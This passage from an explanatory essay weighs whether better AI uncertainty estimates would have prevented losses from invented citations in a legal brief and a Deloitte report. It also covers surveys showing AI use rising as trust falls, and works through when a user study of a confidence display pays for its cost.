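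In May, a retired judge overseeing part of *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance lawsuit in California, ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief prepared with AI tools. He wrote that the authorities it cited had at least intrigued him until he tried to look them up. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the decisions did not exist.

In October, the Associated Press reported that the consulting firm Deloitte would repay part of its fee for an Australian government report worth A$440,000 (about US$290,000). The report included an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to academic work that did not exist. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system. The government said the report's recommendations had not changed.

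Better uncertainty estimates would have prevented this harm only if they had given the wrong statement low confidence and a person or program had received that estimate and acted differently because of it. Cursor's case fits these conditions best, because software could have withheld a low-confidence reply and passed the question to a person. Benchmark scores suit this kind of automatic selection. But the company could also have prevented the error by requiring the agent to quote a written policy or say that it had found none.

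A warning would have added less for the lawyers and consultants. They already had a professional duty to check their references, and anyone can look up whether a court decision exists. A low confidence score beside two of the 27 citations might have prompted someone to check those two. It might also have encouraged them to skip the other 25, as some readers of the detailed display in the medical experiment seemed to do. The losses in all three cases came from wrong statements that nobody checked, and no one has tested what share of those losses a better uncertainty estimate would have prevented.

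### Use can rise while trust falls

Users may also stay with a system they no longer trust. Warren and colleagues asked their eight interviewees to imagine a chatbot that was highly confident and wrong. The interviewees saw this as a serious problem that would discourage them from using it again, and one 17-year-old said he would "probably not use AI again". They found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable. But they were predicting how they would react to an imagined event, and people don't always do what they predict.

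Repeated surveys suggest that many people keep using AI tools even as trust in them falls. In the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. Meanwhile, the share who trusted the accuracy of the tools' output fell from 43% to 33%, and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%. A survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that in 17 countries, trust in AI fell and worry about it rose as its use spread between 2022 and the survey's 2025 edition.

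These surveys cannot show that confident errors caused the fall in trust. Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part and are not the same people each year. As AI tools spread, sceptics may also start using them because their employers expect it. A fall in trust can also be an improvement if people had trusted the tools too much, as participants in laboratory experiments often did at first.

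Rising use therefore weakens the prediction that errors will drive users away, but it does not show that lost trust does no harm. Suppose a programmer keeps using an assistant but spends 30 more seconds checking each of 20 answers a day. This adds ten minutes a day, or about 37 hours in a working year of 220 days, without changing the company's usage figures. The extra checking may be worthwhile if the assistant is often wrong, so a company would need to know how many of the extra checks found an error. A good uncertainty estimate could reduce unnecessary checking by showing her which answers to check.

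### When a study would pay for itself

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose a user study costs $50,000 and has a 5% chance of averting a serious failure. Its expected benefit is 5% of what the failure would cost, so the study pays for itself if the failure would cost more than

$50,000 / 0.05 = $1 million.

The 5% could come from multiplying a 20% chance that the uncertainty display has a serious fault, a 50% chance that the study detects it, and a 50% chance that the developer then fixes it in time. If managers would release the product regardless of the findings, the last chance is zero and so is the benefit.

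Delay adds to the cost of the study. If the study delays a release by four weeks, and each week costs users and the developer a combined $25,000 in lost benefits, the total cost is $150,000. The failure would then have to cost more than $3 million for the study to be worthwhile.

| Assumptions | Failure cost at which the study pays |
|---|---|
| $50,000 study, no delay | $1 million |
| $50,000 study, four weeks' delay | $3 million |
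| $50,000 study, no delay, developer bears a tenth of the failure's cost | $10 million |
| $4,100 study with online workers, no delay | $82,000 |

The third row shows the threshold for the developer. If patients, clients or other companies bear most of the loss, a study can be worthwhile for society and still look like a bad investment to the company paying for it. The last row uses the earlier price for comparing two methods with a control group. At that price, even a modest failure would justify the study if online workers could reveal the fault. A fault that only doctors would notice needs a more expensive study.

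The recorded losses from the three language-model cases are well below $1 million each. A $50,000 study would need about a 17% chance of preventing a $290,000 loss, the full value of the Deloitte contract, to justify its cost. But a single product can have millions of users. If a misleading confidence display wastes one dollar's worth of time for each of a million people, the total loss is $1 million, more than any of the three recorded losses.

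Delaying a system that works can do as much harm as deploying one that fails. If UCHealth's estimate is right, postponing its programme by four weeks would have led to about 29 more deaths. A developer can avoid some of this harm by running the study alongside silent tests, or by releasing the product to a small group first. The developer can also release the product's answers while still testing the uncertainty display, and add the display later. This is safe only if people do not read the missing estimate as a sign of confidence, which the capitals game suggests they may.

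Devic and colleagues' reply could be right for a widely used medical system and wrong for a small tool whose users can easily check its answers. No published study appears to have measured how often a user study averts a failure, how much of a failure's cost comes from a poor uncertainty estimate, or how much a developer loses when users trust a product less but keep using it. The cost of delay is also unknown for most products. Companies are best placed to start measuring the loss from reduced trust, because they could record how often users check answers, change their settings or cancel after discovering a confident error.
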